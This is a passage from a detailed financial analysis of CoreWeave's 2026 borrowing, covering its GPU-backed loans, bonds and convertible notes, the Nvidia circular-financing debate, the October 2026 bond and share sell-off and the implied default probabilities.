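If the customer stops paying, the largest DDTL's reserves cover about three months of running costs, interest and principal. After a default, the lenders can take over the chips and the subsidiary and look for another customer. CoreWeave guarantees its four earlier DDTLs in full, so those lenders can also claim any shortfall from the parent.

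The largest DDTL is non-recourse, so its lenders generally cannot pursue CoreWeave itself for repayment. tscsw lists narrow exceptions, including fraud, misuse of the collateral, willful damage and a voluntary bankruptcy filing for the subsidiary. CoreWeave's investor presentation described a guarantee that also covered the installation of the GPUs, but tscsw found no such promise in the contract.

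If the parent, CoreWeave, Inc., goes bankrupt, the subsidiary keeps all its cash, and the parent's other creditors get none of it for the time being. The subsidiary also keeps its cash after a breach serious enough to let the customer end its contract, even if the customer stays. This protects the lenders from the parent's debts, but they still depend on the parent's staff and software to run the chips. A disorderly bankruptcy could interrupt the service and therefore the customer's payments.

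### The $8.5 billion loan of March 2026

CoreWeave closed its largest delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), DDTL 4.0, at the end of March 2026. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind it at $19 billion or more. Meta's first contract was worth up to $14.2 billion, so the collateral probably also includes part of the order Meta signed that week.

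The subsidiary can borrow about $7.5 billion at first and up to $8.5 billion once the data centers are running steadily, according to CoreWeave. It has until the end of June 2027 to draw the money and until March 2032 to repay it. About $4.5 billion of the loan has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark US overnight rate. The other $4 billion has a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent.

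The full cost is somewhat higher. CoreWeave recorded $142 million of financing costs for the loan and pays 0.5 percent a year on the part it has not drawn. It reported an effective rate of 7 percent on the $1.3 billion it had drawn by the end of March.

Lenders also keep close control of the equipment. Every chip must be at an approved site and belong to a specific deployment, and lenders must have a contractual right to enter the building, according to The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026).

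### An investment-grade loan for a company with a junk rating

Moody's rated the loan A3, and DBRS, another rating agency, rated it A (low). Both ratings are four steps above the highest junk rating. CoreWeave itself had junk ratings from the three largest agencies, including a Ba3 that Moody's gave it in May 2025, six steps below its rating of the loan.

Moody's was concerned about the parent's high debt, dependence on two customers and heavy spending, which the agency expected to exceed the cash coming in until at least 2026 (*CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody’s, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1*). Fitch gave a similar rating, BB-, but with a positive outlook, partly because CoreWeave bought equipment only after signing customers (*Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included*, 2025). S&P Global Ratings' *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer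 Credit Rating, Outlook Stable* (2025) rated the company one step lower, at B+.

DDTL 4.0 avoids much of what worried the agencies. Its lenders depend on payments from Meta, which Moody's rates A1, and the parent's other creditors cannot easily reach that money. The lenders still face the risk that CoreWeave installs the chips late or runs them badly.

DBRS considered that risk manageable. In the passages tscsw quotes, the agency gives a coverage ratio of 1.20 once the data centers are running and calls the required availability "highly achievable". It also found that the subsidiary could still pay the lenders if there was further downtime after Meta began deducting money from its payments.

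In that last case the ratio would be 1.0, so the parent would receive nothing and might have to put money in. The loan can therefore deserve its A3 rating while CoreWeave's shareholders do badly. The newsletter tscsw bases its case against the company on this difference, and is right about it. But it has much less evidence that such a shortfall is likely, because CoreWeave removed the service standards from the public copy of the contract.

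### How much of the better price is due to Meta

CoreWeave presented DDTL 4.0 as progress in "reducing its cost of capital". In the table, effective rates include fees.

| Loan | Agreed | Maximum ($ billion) | Margin over SOFR (percentage points) | Effective rate | Owed at end of March 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | 2.3 | – | 15% | 1.4 |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | 7.6 | – | 11% | 4.4 |
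| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | 2.6 | 4.00 | 9% | 1.7 |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 9% | 3.0 |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 7% | 1.3 |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | 3.1 | 4.50 | – | – |

CoreWeave's interest rates fell early on partly because lenders gained experience. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone had to create a template for lending against AI chips in 2023, according to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*. Later lenders could copy the structure and see that CoreWeave was repaying its loans. CoreWeave estimated that the fall in its average rate in 2025 alone was saving it about $700 million a year.

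The drop in loan margin in March 2026 is mostly due to Meta, whose promise lenders evidently valued far more than CoreWeave's. DDTL 3.0, which paid for equipment to serve OpenAI, had a margin of 4 points even though its parent, CoreWeave, fully guaranteed it. DDTL 4.0 had no such guarantee, yet its margin was 1.75 points lower.

DDTL 5.0 closed seven weeks after DDTL 4.0 with the same lead banks and a similar structure, but the customers behind it were OpenAI and Cohere, neither of which had a credit rating. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, five steps below A3. CoreWeave (2026) said strong demand had reduced the price by half a point during the sale, but the margin was still twice that of DDTL 4.0. Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* focuses on the gap between the two loans.

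CoreWeave paid half a percentage point more over SOFR on DDTL 5.0 than on the OpenAI loan of July 2025. The comparison is imperfect because CoreWeave sold DDTL 5.0 to a wider group of investors, who may have wanted a higher return on a new kind of loan. But they also got a stricter coverage test, with a minimum ratio of 1.35, which should have lowered the rate. CoreWeave's borrowing costs can therefore rise again if more of its new business comes from AI start-ups.

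### What the lower rate saves

If CoreWeave borrows $1 billion at a yearly interest rate of r and repays it in six equal yearly payments, each payment is $1 billion × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁶). That is about $203 million at 5.9 percent and about $223 million at 9 percent.

The lower rate saves $20 million a year, or $121 million in total. Total interest falls by more than a third, but the yearly payment falls by only 9 percent because most of it is principal. If the loan had to be repaid in five years, the yearly payment at 5.9 percent would be $237 million, which is more than the payment at 9 percent over six years. An extra year to repay therefore lowers CoreWeave's yearly payment more than a three-point cut in the rate does.

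By the same calculation, equipment that CoreWeave buys entirely with six-year loans at these rates has to produce 20 to 22 percent of its cost in cash each year to cover the payments. Cape Fear Advisors, in *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, put the actual figure for early 2026 at 12.8 percent of the cost of all equipment in service.

That figure is a little unfair to CoreWeave, because some of the equipment had only just entered service. Dividing adjusted EBITDA by the quarter's average equipment gives about 17 percent, which is still too low. The company can survive on less than 20 percent, because some of the equipment will last longer than six years and CoreWeave paid for part of it with shares and prepayments. The invented contract produces 25 percent, and CoreWeave's established contracts may well do the same, but in early 2026 the business as a whole did not yet earn enough to pay for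 its equipment in six years without outside money.

### Bonds, convertible notes and supplier credit

CoreWeave also borrows at the parent-company level, mostly without pledging chips or contracts. In April 2026 it sold $2.75 billion of high-yield (junk) bonds, which pay 9.75 percent interest and mature in 2031. It first sold $1.75 billion, after increasing the offering by $500 million, and sold another $1 billion a week later, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.75 Billion Notes Offerings* (2026).

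Demand was strong, but the interest rate was high. CoreWeave's two 2025 bond issues paid 9.25 and 9 percent, so its unsecured borrowing had become more expensive, while its best chip-backed loan had become cheaper. According to tscsw, an index of US bonds rated single-B yielded 7.31 percent that month.

tscsw argues that each new DDTL leaves less for the parent's bondholders, because another customer's payments go to a separate group of lenders first. This is true of the order of payment. But CoreWeave could hardly have bought the chips for Meta without such a loan, and any cash left over is money the bondholders would not otherwise have had. They are worse off only if CoreWeave pledges contracts that used to support the parent, or if the parent has to rescue a subsidiary.

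In the same month, CoreWeave sold $4 billion of convertible notes due in 2032. They pay only 1.75 percent interest because holders can exchange them for shares if the share price rises far enough. Fortune (2026) described this as a bet that CoreWeave's shares will rise. In return for the low rate, existing shareholders give up part of that gain.

CoreWeave spent $492 million on capped calls, options that offset some of the new shares it would issue if the notes convert, up to a set share price. If the share price never rises enough to make converting the notes or exercising the options worthwhile, the notes will have cost CoreWeave roughly 4 percent a year, including the price of the options, well below the 9.75 percent it pays on its bonds.

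Equipment manufacturers had lent another $4.7 billion by letting CoreWeave pay over time. This credit and a smaller amount from a software supplier had an effective interest rate of 10 percent. CoreWeave paid an average of 9.1 percent across all its debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Price of the Seat*. DDTL 4.0 had little effect on that average because CoreWeave had drawn so little of it.

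Landlords in effect finance the buildings, but some need help from CoreWeave. CoreWeave had provided $314 million of letters of credit, mostly to guarantee rent. It had also lent one data center company $303 million at 13 percent interest to buy power equipment for a site that CoreWeave uses.

### New shares for Nvidia and Jane Street

Two commercial partners bought new CoreWeave shares in early 2026. Nvidia invested $2 billion in January at $87.20 a share. Jane Street invested $1 billion in April at $109 a share, shortly after expanding its cloud contract.

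CoreWeave never has to repay this $3 billion or pay interest on it. Both purchases also helped meet the lenders' requirement that some funding come from shareholders. They were small compared with the $31–35 billion of capital expenditure CoreWeave planned for 2026, but each dollar of new shares can support more than a dollar of borrowing.

### When the money falls due

The table shows the debt CoreWeave owed as of March 31, 2026, and the rent on leases that had already begun. It leaves out interest and at least $59 billion of rent on leases that had not begun.

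| | Debt principal ($ million) | Rent ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2026 | 6,066 | 1,048 | 7,114 |
| 2027 | 5,652 | 1,450 | 7,102 |
| 2028 | 3,802 | 1,570 | 5,372 |
| 2029 | 2,894 | 1,553 | 4,447 |
| 2030 | 2,348 | 1,447 | 3,795 |
| 2031 and later | 4,387 | 9,910 | 14,297 |
| Total | 25,149 | 16,978 | 42,127 |

Nearly half the debt was due by the end of 2027. Much of the debt due in 2026, which tscsw calls a "maturity wall", is repaid in regular instalments that customers' payments are meant to cover. In the first quarter, CoreWeave reduced two of its delayed-draw term loans, DDTL 1.0 and 2.0, by a combined $727 million.

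CoreWeave's own business could probably cover most of the remaining 2026 debt repayments. In the first quarter, it generated 47 cents of cash per dollar of revenue after rent and interest. At that rate, the $10.4 billion of revenue it expected from April to December would produce $4.9 billion, which is about $1.2 billion less than the $6.1 billion of principal due and would leave nothing for new chips.

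CoreWeave's April financing easily covered that gap. The company also used it to repay $1.5 billion drawn on its revolving credit facility, a reusable bank credit line. After these transactions, CoreWeave owed about $30 billion in principal, before any further draws on its delayed-draw term loans.

But the new bonds and notes also postponed the problem to a more difficult time. They brought CoreWeave's parent-level bonds and convertible notes due in 2031 and 2032 to about $11 billion. By then, revenue from contracts signed by March 2026 will be well below its peak, and Meta's contracts will be ending. The DDTL lenders can rely on CoreWeave's first customers, while the holders of these bonds and notes depend on renewals, new customers or new lenders. Convertible notes make up $6.6 billion of this debt, which CoreWeave could settle in shares if the share price were high enough.

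CoreWeave is also exposed to a rise in interest rates before then. It says each percentage point would add about $32 million to its quarterly interest expense, because it has not protected most of its floating-rate debt against an increase. DDTL 4.0's lenders require such protection for at least 95 percent of that loan's floating-rate portion after June 2027.

### The charge of circular financing

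Critics of the AI industry say some of its demand is circular. A supplier gives money to a customer, the customer uses it to buy the supplier's products, and both look more successful than they are. CoreWeave is an obvious target because Nvidia makes all its GPUs, owns part of the company and has promised to buy computing power from it.

Nvidia owned 47.2 million CoreWeave shares in January 2026, or 11.5 percent of the main class, according to vesperosint's *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase that month did not add to CoreWeave's revenue or backlog, but it may have increased Nvidia's own sales, because CoreWeave spends most of its capital on equipment built around Nvidia's chips.

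Nvidia's $2 billion investment equals only about 6 percent of CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026, but it could also help CoreWeave borrow more. If lenders add $2 for every dollar from shareholders, as in the invented contract, Nvidia's money would support $6 billion of purchases, or nearly a fifth of the planned spending.

Nvidia's September 2025 guarantee, which covers $6.3 billion of unsold capacity through April 2032, affects reported demand more directly. Until CoreWeave finds another customer for that capacity, its backlog can include revenue that exists only because Nvidia, its supplier, wants its chips in use. But the part of the backlog that would include most of this agreement was only $0.6 billion by March 2026, so the agreement did little to inflate the total.

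The guarantee probably has more influence on what CoreWeave can build. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* argues that lenders like a supplier's guarantee on top of long customer contracts. CoreWeave can then order more chips before it has found customers for all of them, which brings forward Nvidia's sales. If demand is weak, Nvidia has to pay for some of the idle computing power.

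Nvidia also uses CoreWeave's clusters for its own research, according to the researcher Lockwood. Nvidia needs this service, but CoreWeave is still earning revenue from a company that supplies and partly owns it.

Other partners also have several roles. Magnetar has been a lender and an early investor, and it pays for computing used by companies in which it invests. Jane Street is a customer and a shareholder, but both its cloud payments and its $1 billion investment went to CoreWeave, so CoreWeave did not fund those sales. CoreWeave's 2025 deal with OpenAI comes closer to fitting the criticism because CoreWeave gave its customer shares, though they were worth only about 3 percent of the contract.

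Supplier credit is larger than Nvidia's share purchase but gets less attention. Manufacturers let CoreWeave pay for $4.7 billion of equipment over several years, so they can report sales before they receive all the money. This is common in many industries, but it makes equipment sales a less reliable sign of how much customers can afford.

CoreWeave called its $6.3 billion agreement with Nvidia a "strategic collaboration" to expand GPU infrastructure and speed up AI innovation. More broadly, it defends its spending by saying that it ties purchases to long-term customer contracts, so outside demand comes first. The contracts with Microsoft, Meta and Jane Street support this defense, since none of the three needs Nvidia's money to pay its bills. The Nvidia guarantee fits the defense less well, because it is meant to cover capacity that other customers have not bought.

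OpenAI is a more serious concern than Nvidia's shares. If outside investors stop funding OpenAI, CoreWeave could lose far more revenue than Nvidia has promised to replace.

vesperosint goes further and argues that, because of the guarantee, CoreWeave cannot fail unless Nvidia allows it. The amounts do not support that. Spread over its term, $6.3 billion is less than $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave had $7.1 billion of principal and rent due in 2027 alone. Nvidia could choose to provide more to protect a large customer, but the agreement does not oblige it to.

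## From the August results to the October fall in shares and bonds

In May 2026, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal blamed CoreWeave's thin margin on new capacity that cost money before it earned any. The second-quarter results on August 11 were the first test of that explanation, and the margin improved. The shares rose more than 14 percent in after-hours trading, according to Gerut's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (2026), but fell 15.5 percent in one day nine weeks later.

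### The second-quarter results

CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue near the top of its May forecast and adjusted operating income well above it.

| $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | May forecast for the second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,078 | 2,575 | 2,450–2,600 |
| Adjusted operating income | 21 | 128 | 30–90 |
| Operating loss | −144 | −49 | – |
| Net interest | −536 | −640 | −650 to −730 |
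| Net loss | −740 | −626 | – |

Revenue also slightly exceeded the $2.56 billion that analysts expected, but they had expected $2.69 billion before CoreWeave gave its forecast in May.

The net loss shrank because other income was $101 million higher and tax was $22 million lower. The operating result improved by $95 million, but a $104 million rise in interest expense more than offset that. CoreWeave's adjusted net loss, which seems to leave out most of the other income, fell only slightly, from $589 million to $567 million.

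Operations brought in $679 million of cash, down from $2,984 million in the first quarter. Customers owed CoreWeave more at the end of the quarter than at the start, and the company paid many of the operating bills it had put off. Without these timing effects, the business would have generated $1,212 million, or 47% of revenue, the same share as in the first quarter.

Debt grew much faster than the backlog. It rose from $24.9 billion to $35.1 billion in three months, partly because CoreWeave sold another $1.25 billion of bonds at 9.625 percent and €2 billion at 8.5 percent in June, according to CoreWeave (2026). Operating lease liabilities rose from $10.1 billion to $16.3 billion. The backlog rose from $99.4 billion to $104.2 billion. Adding back the quarter's revenue gives about $7.4 billion of new business, compared with $34.7 billion in the first quarter. The backlog was three times the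 debt at the end of June, down from four times in March.

CoreWeave said it had signed more than $25 billion of further commitments in the first weeks of the third quarter. The ratio would have been about 3.7 with those included. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Agrawal added that more than half of the June backlog came from contracts on which delivery had begun, and that he expected this share to reach two-thirds by the end of the year. That is reassuring about whether customers will start paying, but a contract apparently counts in full once CoreWeave has delivered its first capacity, so much of that half may still depend on unfinished buildings.

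### Whether early costs explained the thin margin

The adjusted operating margin rose from 1 to 5 percent while active power grew by nearly half, to 1.5 gigawatts. The two largest cost lines fell from 96 to 93 cents per dollar of revenue, and depreciation and amortization fell from 55 to 54 cents. Agrawal had promised changes in this direction, but the two cost lines would have to fall to about 75 or 80 cents to confirm his explanation.

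More than 300 of the quarter's nearly 500 new megawatts arrived in June, so most of their early costs would fall in the third quarter rather than the second. Michael Turrin, an analyst at Wells Fargo, pointed out that revenue had grown by about as much as in the previous quarter even though CoreWeave had added much more power. Agrawal replied that the revenue from the June capacity would follow in the third and fourth quarters.

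The margin fell after CoreWeave last added a lot of capacity at once, in late 2025. This time the company forecast that the margin would keep rising, to about 6.5 percent in the third quarter at the midpoint of its ranges. Such a result right after the June additions would be much better evidence for Agrawal's explanation.

If margins rise further as new contracts begin, higher prices will make it difficult to tell how much of the increase is due to the end of early costs and how much to a shortage of chips. Chief executive Michael Intrator said contracts signed in the second quarter should have contribution margins 5 to 10 percentage points above those of recent quarters, and in July CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent. Most existing customers pay fixed prices, so neither the new contracts nor the price increase can explain much of the second-quarter improvement.

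### A larger plan for 2026

CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast for the year from $12–13 billion to $12.4–13.2 billion. It also raised its capital expenditure forecast by $4 billion, to $35–39 billion, and now expected to have more than 1.85 gigawatts running by December. The midpoint of the revenue forecast rose by only $300 million because much of the extra equipment would start producing revenue only late in the year or in 2027.

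To reach the midpoints of its new forecast ranges, CoreWeave would have to earn about $680 million of adjusted operating income in the fourth quarter, nearly two-thirds of the total for the year. That would be a margin of about 15 percent on $4.6 billion of revenue.

In May, a margin of 15 percent at the end of the year would have been enough to cover the next quarter's forecast interest. By August, CoreWeave expected third-quarter interest of $860–940 million, which would take a margin of almost 20 percent on fourth-quarter revenue to cover. The business was becoming more profitable, but its interest bill was growing faster than its operating profit.

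Agrawal responded to worries about debt by saying that revenue from a typical five-year contract repays the loan used to buy its chips, with cash left over. When the contract ends, he said, the equipment carries no debt, and whatever the next customer pays is a bonus. Most of CoreWeave's chip-backed loans work this way, but not the one it had announced the day before.

### New borrowing in the third quarter

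That loan, DDTL 5.5, is for $2.6 billion. It runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, according to CoreWeave (2026). In the loan's final two years or so, the lenders depend on renewals or new customers.

If CoreWeave repaid the loan in five equal yearly payments at 9 percent interest, it would still owe about 45 percent, or $1.2 billion, after three years. CoreWeave would then need the second contract to repay the debt. In return, it can serve companies that pay more for a shorter term because they do not want to commit for five years.

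CoreWeave presented the loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, but the lenders charged for the risk. The interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) noted that CoreWeave paid less on recent loans. In May, it paid 4.5 points above SOFR on DDTL 5.0, which has the same Ba2 rating from Moody's. Agrawal said the new loan was priced during "one of the most dislocated weeks for credit this year", so the extra point probably reflects both the shorter contracts and a bad week.

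On September 17, CoreWeave announced a sale of $3 billion of convertible notes, and it eventually sold about $4.2 billion. The same day, it arranged to sell up to 35 million new shares over time at market prices, according to TMTPost's *CoreWeave拟发行30亿美元可转债，并计划推进至多3500万股股票发行*. Those shares were worth up to $2.92 billion, according to Sunil's *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave plans $3 billion debt offering amid AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

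That works out at about $83 a share, less than Nvidia had paid in January ($87.20) or Jane Street in April ($109). Investors already had doubts. Hess (2026), in *CoreWeave launches US$3 billion bond sale amid growing revenue, debt*, mentioned concerns about the company's finances, strong competition and a possible AI slowdown.

The share program also tied CoreWeave's funding more closely to its share price. Each $10 fall in the price reduces the amount 35 million shares can raise by $350 million. A lower price can also limit new chip-backed loans, because new shares count toward the parent company's required contribution.

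### Why a bond's price falls when its yield rises

The $2.75 billion of 9.75 percent notes from April attracted the most attention of the bonds in October. They mature on October 1, 2031, and CoreWeave sold the last $1 billion at 102 percent of face value, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s US$1 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2026).

The payments on such a bond are fixed. For every $100 of face value, CoreWeave pays $9.75 a year and returns the $100 in 2031, whatever the bond's market price. Someone who buys it for $81 gets the same payments for less money and so earns a higher return. The yield is the yearly return, y, that makes the remaining payments worth today's price. With five years left and one payment a year:

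price = 9.75/(1 + y) + 9.75/(1 + y)² + 9.75/(1 + y)³ + 9.75/(1 + y)⁴ + 109.75/(1 + y)⁵

The bond's payments are fixed, so its price has to fall if investors want a higher return. The yield is 9.75 percent at a price of $100, 12 percent at $92, and about 15.5 percent at $81.

The yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds shows roughly what the company would have to pay on new ones, though a higher yield does not increase what it pays on those already sold. Borrowing $2.75 billion at 16 percent instead of 9.75 percent would cost another $172 million a year.

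### The week of October 12

On Monday, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost about 881 basis points a year, or $881,000 for every $10 million of debt, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The price was 547 basis points at the end of June. Investors sold the bonds heavily on Tuesday. The shares lost roughly 5 percent over the two days, calculated from the later daily and weekly figures.

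On Wednesday, October 14, the US government reported higher inflation for September than investors had expected. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly rose above 5.30 percent, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). CoreWeave's 2031 bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar, a yield of more than 15 percent, and its shares closed down 15.5 percent.

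That day, Intrator wrote to employees that when a company is building a new kind of technology business, "there will be periods of time when the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He added that he was confident in the business model.

On Thursday, the bond yield briefly passed 16 percent and the price of default insurance reached a record of about 1,000 basis points. The shares fell another 6 percent before the market opened, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). They then recovered to close up 5.9 percent, as KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* reported the next morning.

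The recovery did not last. The shares lost more than 25 percent over the five trading days through Friday, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). They were down a little over 15 percent at Thursday's close, so if both figures are right, they fell by more than 10 percent on Friday alone. The following Monday they fell another 0.4 percent, while the Nasdaq Composite index gained about 1 percent.

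CoreWeave told MarketWatch that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog is larger than the debt, but CoreWeave has to pay its running costs out of it first. At the second quarter's adjusted EBITDA margin of 59 percent, the $104.2 billion backlog would leave about $61 billion. Customers had prepaid $9.7 billion of the backlog, which reduces the cash still to come to about $51 billion. That has to cover interest, the $35.1 billion of debt from June, and chips CoreWeave has yet to buy for the same contracts. So the statement holds only if CoreWeave can finish the data centers, and it needs to keep borrowing to do that.

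### What the timing supports

Analysts at BCA Research, an investment research firm, blamed the inflation report. They called CoreWeave "a highly indebted play on future data center demand" and said other technology companies were, on average, much less sensitive to interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised its benchmark rate in September for the first time since 2023, and investors expected it might do so again before year-end.

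The report may well have triggered the share sale on Wednesday, but most of the fall in the bonds came before it. KSL reported on Friday morning that the 2031 bond was down about 3 cents on the dollar for the week, but it had lost about 20 cents since April. The price of default insurance had also risen 61 percent between the end of June and Monday, two days before the report.

The direct effect of interest rates was also small. At these prices, an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the bond's yield lowers its price by about half a cent. CoreWeave had said that a one-percentage-point rise in rates would add about $32 million a quarter to interest on its floating-rate debt as of March, compared with the roughly $900 million it expected to pay in total. The rise in government bond yields reversed by the end of Wednesday, while CoreWeave's own yield went higher on Thursday.

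The timing fits worries about CoreWeave's borrowing better. The bond's five weeks of decline through October 16 began the week CoreWeave announced the convertible notes and the share program. Craig Manchuck, a bond portfolio manager at Osterweis Capital Management, described a fear that the company had borrowed too much too fast and might run out of ways to raise more. But the Federal Reserve's September increase came at about the same time, so the start of the decline alone is not enough to distinguish between the two causes.

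Reuters put CoreWeave's debt at around $50 billion, but the June debt plus the new convertible notes comes to about $39 billion. CoreWeave may have drawn more on its chip-backed loans since June, or Reuters may have included leases.

Doubts about AI spending in general were also growing. An index of semiconductor shares fell on each of the six trading days through Wednesday, and several companies, including the Australian data center operator Firmus, had delayed their stock market listings. These doubts can explain why CoreWeave's shares fell, but not why they fell so much further than others. The semiconductor index was down 7.5 percent for the month by Wednesday's close, while CoreWeave had lost about a fifth of its value by Thursday's close, even after that day's recovery.

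Since at least September, investors had most likely been losing confidence in CoreWeave's ability to keep borrowing, as they became more doubtful about AI spending and interest rates rose. The inflation report then made a bad week worse. Phillips and Peck also found it hard to name an immediate cause for Wednesday's sale.

### What a price of 1,000 basis points implies

Reuters reported that the price of default insurance implied a nearly 63 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier.

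The insurance is a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly price, s, expressed as a share of the insured debt. If the company defaults and lenders recover a share R of the debt, the seller pays the remaining 1 − R.

Suppose the company has the same chance of default, h, in every short period, expressed as a yearly rate. The seller expects to pay out h × (1 − R) a year. For the contract to be fair to both sides, the price must equal that amount:

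s = h × (1 − R), so h = s/(1 − R)

The chance that the company gets through T years without defaulting is exp(−hT), because it has to survive each short period in turn. The chance of a default within T years is therefore:

1 − exp(−sT/(1 − R))

A spread of 1,000 basis points (s = 0.10) implies a five-year default probability of 1 − exp(−0.5/0.6), or about 57 percent, with 40 percent recovery. With 50 percent recovery, the probability is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 percent.

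| Date in 2026 | Price (basis points) | Implied default chance, 40% recovery | Implied default chance, 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | 37% | 42% |
| October 12 | 881 | 52% | 59% |
| October 15 | About 1,000 | 57% | 63% |

The reported 63 percent therefore matches a recovery of about half. A higher recovery means the seller loses less on each default, so defaults must be more likely to justify the same price.

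These percentages are not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that sellers charge exactly what they expect to lose, and few would take the risk on those terms. Sellers want extra pay because CoreWeave is most likely to default in a slump in AI spending, when their other investments would probably be losing money too. The price can also rise because lenders who hold a lot of CoreWeave's debt all want protection at once.

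If half of the 1,000 basis points were a reward for taking the risk, the expected loss would be 500 basis points a year. With 50 percent recovery, the chance of default within five years would then be 39 percent instead of 63. Nobody can observe how the price divides between expected loss and reward for risk. The change since June is more informative than the level, though some of the change could also be a larger reward for risk.

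Losses in a default would also differ between lenders. Holders of the parent company's bonds could lose half their money while the lenders who financed the Meta contracts got all of theirs back.

### How high yields could cause the problem investors feared

The market price of CoreWeave's bonds mattered to the company because it would have to borrow again. It planned to spend about $21 billion on equipment in the second half of 2026 and had roughly $4 billion of debt coming due.

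CoreWeave could probably have managed until the end of the year without selling more bonds. It had $6.9 billion of cash at the end of June, some of it restricted, and then raised about $4.2 billion from the convertible notes. The business would generate nearly $4 billion, at 47 cents per dollar of revenue. CoreWeave also had perhaps $10 billion left to draw on its newest chip-backed loans. Together these roughly match what it needed, although it can use the loans only for particular projects.

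The expansion planned for 2027 was more exposed, and so were the bonds that mature early in the next decade. "You can't refinance it at 15%," David Royal, investment chief at the financial firm Thrivent, told MarketWatch, referring to companies that borrow for relatively short periods. If CoreWeave had to replace bonds paying 9 or 10 percent with bonds paying 15 percent, the interest on that debt would rise by half or more without any new capacity to pay for it. Investors who expect this will ask for an even higher yield, so a loss of confidence can make a default more likely even if every customer keeps paying.

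CoreWeave could still use chip-backed loans. But the parent's contribution had become much more expensive to raise, with its bonds at 81 cents on the dollar and its shares down a quarter in a week.

### Other companies

Other risky borrowers were also under pressure. Bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk range, yielded 12.67 percentage points more than US government bonds on October 13, up from 9.04 points in early May. S&P rated CoreWeave higher, in the B category, but Brian Therien, a bond analyst at Edward Jones, said its bonds were "trading more like triple-C".

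The wider junk bond market was much calmer. Its average yield was 3.16 percentage points above that of government bonds, and a large fund that tracks it was down 0.2 percent for the year. Stephanie Link, chief investment strategist at Hightower Advisors, said the trouble was mostly confined to the most vulnerable borrowers. This is some evidence against a general credit panic, although a broad index would barely move if only a few AI companies were in trouble.

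Shares of Nebius, another neocloud, were heading for their steepest weekly fall in two months. They were down 1.5 percent on Friday morning, compared with 4.1 percent for CoreWeave before the market opened. A neocloud with less debt is less exposed to high yields, but it depends on much the same demand for AI computing.

The owners of CoreWeave's data centers face a different risk. A landlord like Core Scientific, the bitcoin miner that CoreWeave had tried to buy, has spent its own or borrowed money to prepare buildings for one main tenant. If that tenant looks more likely to default, its rent becomes weaker security for the landlord's own loans. CoreWeave's letters of credit give landlords little protection, since at the end of March they equaled only about 3 percent of its operating lease liabilities.

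Landlords with working data centers have some protection even if CoreWeave goes bankrupt. The chips earn nothing without the building, so lenders with a claim on the chips would have good reason to keep the rent paid while customers were still using the service. A landlord with a half-finished building lacks that protection and would have to find another tenant at a time when other neoclouds were probably short of money too.

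## Third-quarter results and the December financing

On November 10, 2026, CoreWeave reported its first operating profit in a year, $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion. After $846 million of interest, it had a net loss of $709 million. The company said it would stop selling unsecured debt at current yields. Four weeks later, it announced more than $9.5 billion of financing from other sources.

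### The first three quarters of 2026

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 2,078 | 2,575 | 3,661 |
| Operating result ($ million) | −144 | −49 | 207 |
| Adjusted operating income ($ million) | 21 | 128 | 379 |
| Net interest ($ million) | −536 | −640 | −846 |
| Net loss ($ million) | −740 | −626 | −709 |
| Operating result per dollar of interest | −$0.27 | −$0.08 | $0.24 |
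| Backlog at quarter-end ($ billion) | 99.4 | 104.2 | 132.5 |
| Debt at quarter-end ($ billion) | 24.9 | 35.1 | 46.9 |
| Backlog divided by debt | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The operating result improved by $256 million from the second quarter, more than the $206 million increase in interest expense. The net loss still grew because other income and tax together worsened the result by about $70 million, after improving it by about $63 million in the second quarter.

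The change in the backlog plus the quarter's revenue gives about $32 billion of new business, most of which CoreWeave had already announced in August. But the backlog fell relative to debt, which rose by $11.8 billion in three months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, traced the new debt to its sources. The four newest chip-backed loans grew by $5.1 billion, while CoreWeave repaid $1.1 billion of the three oldest. The parent company added $8.1 billion through the September convertible notes, $2.7 billion of supplier credit and $1.2 billion from its revolving credit line. These additions explain why Reuters' October figure of about $50 billion was so far above the debt reported for June.

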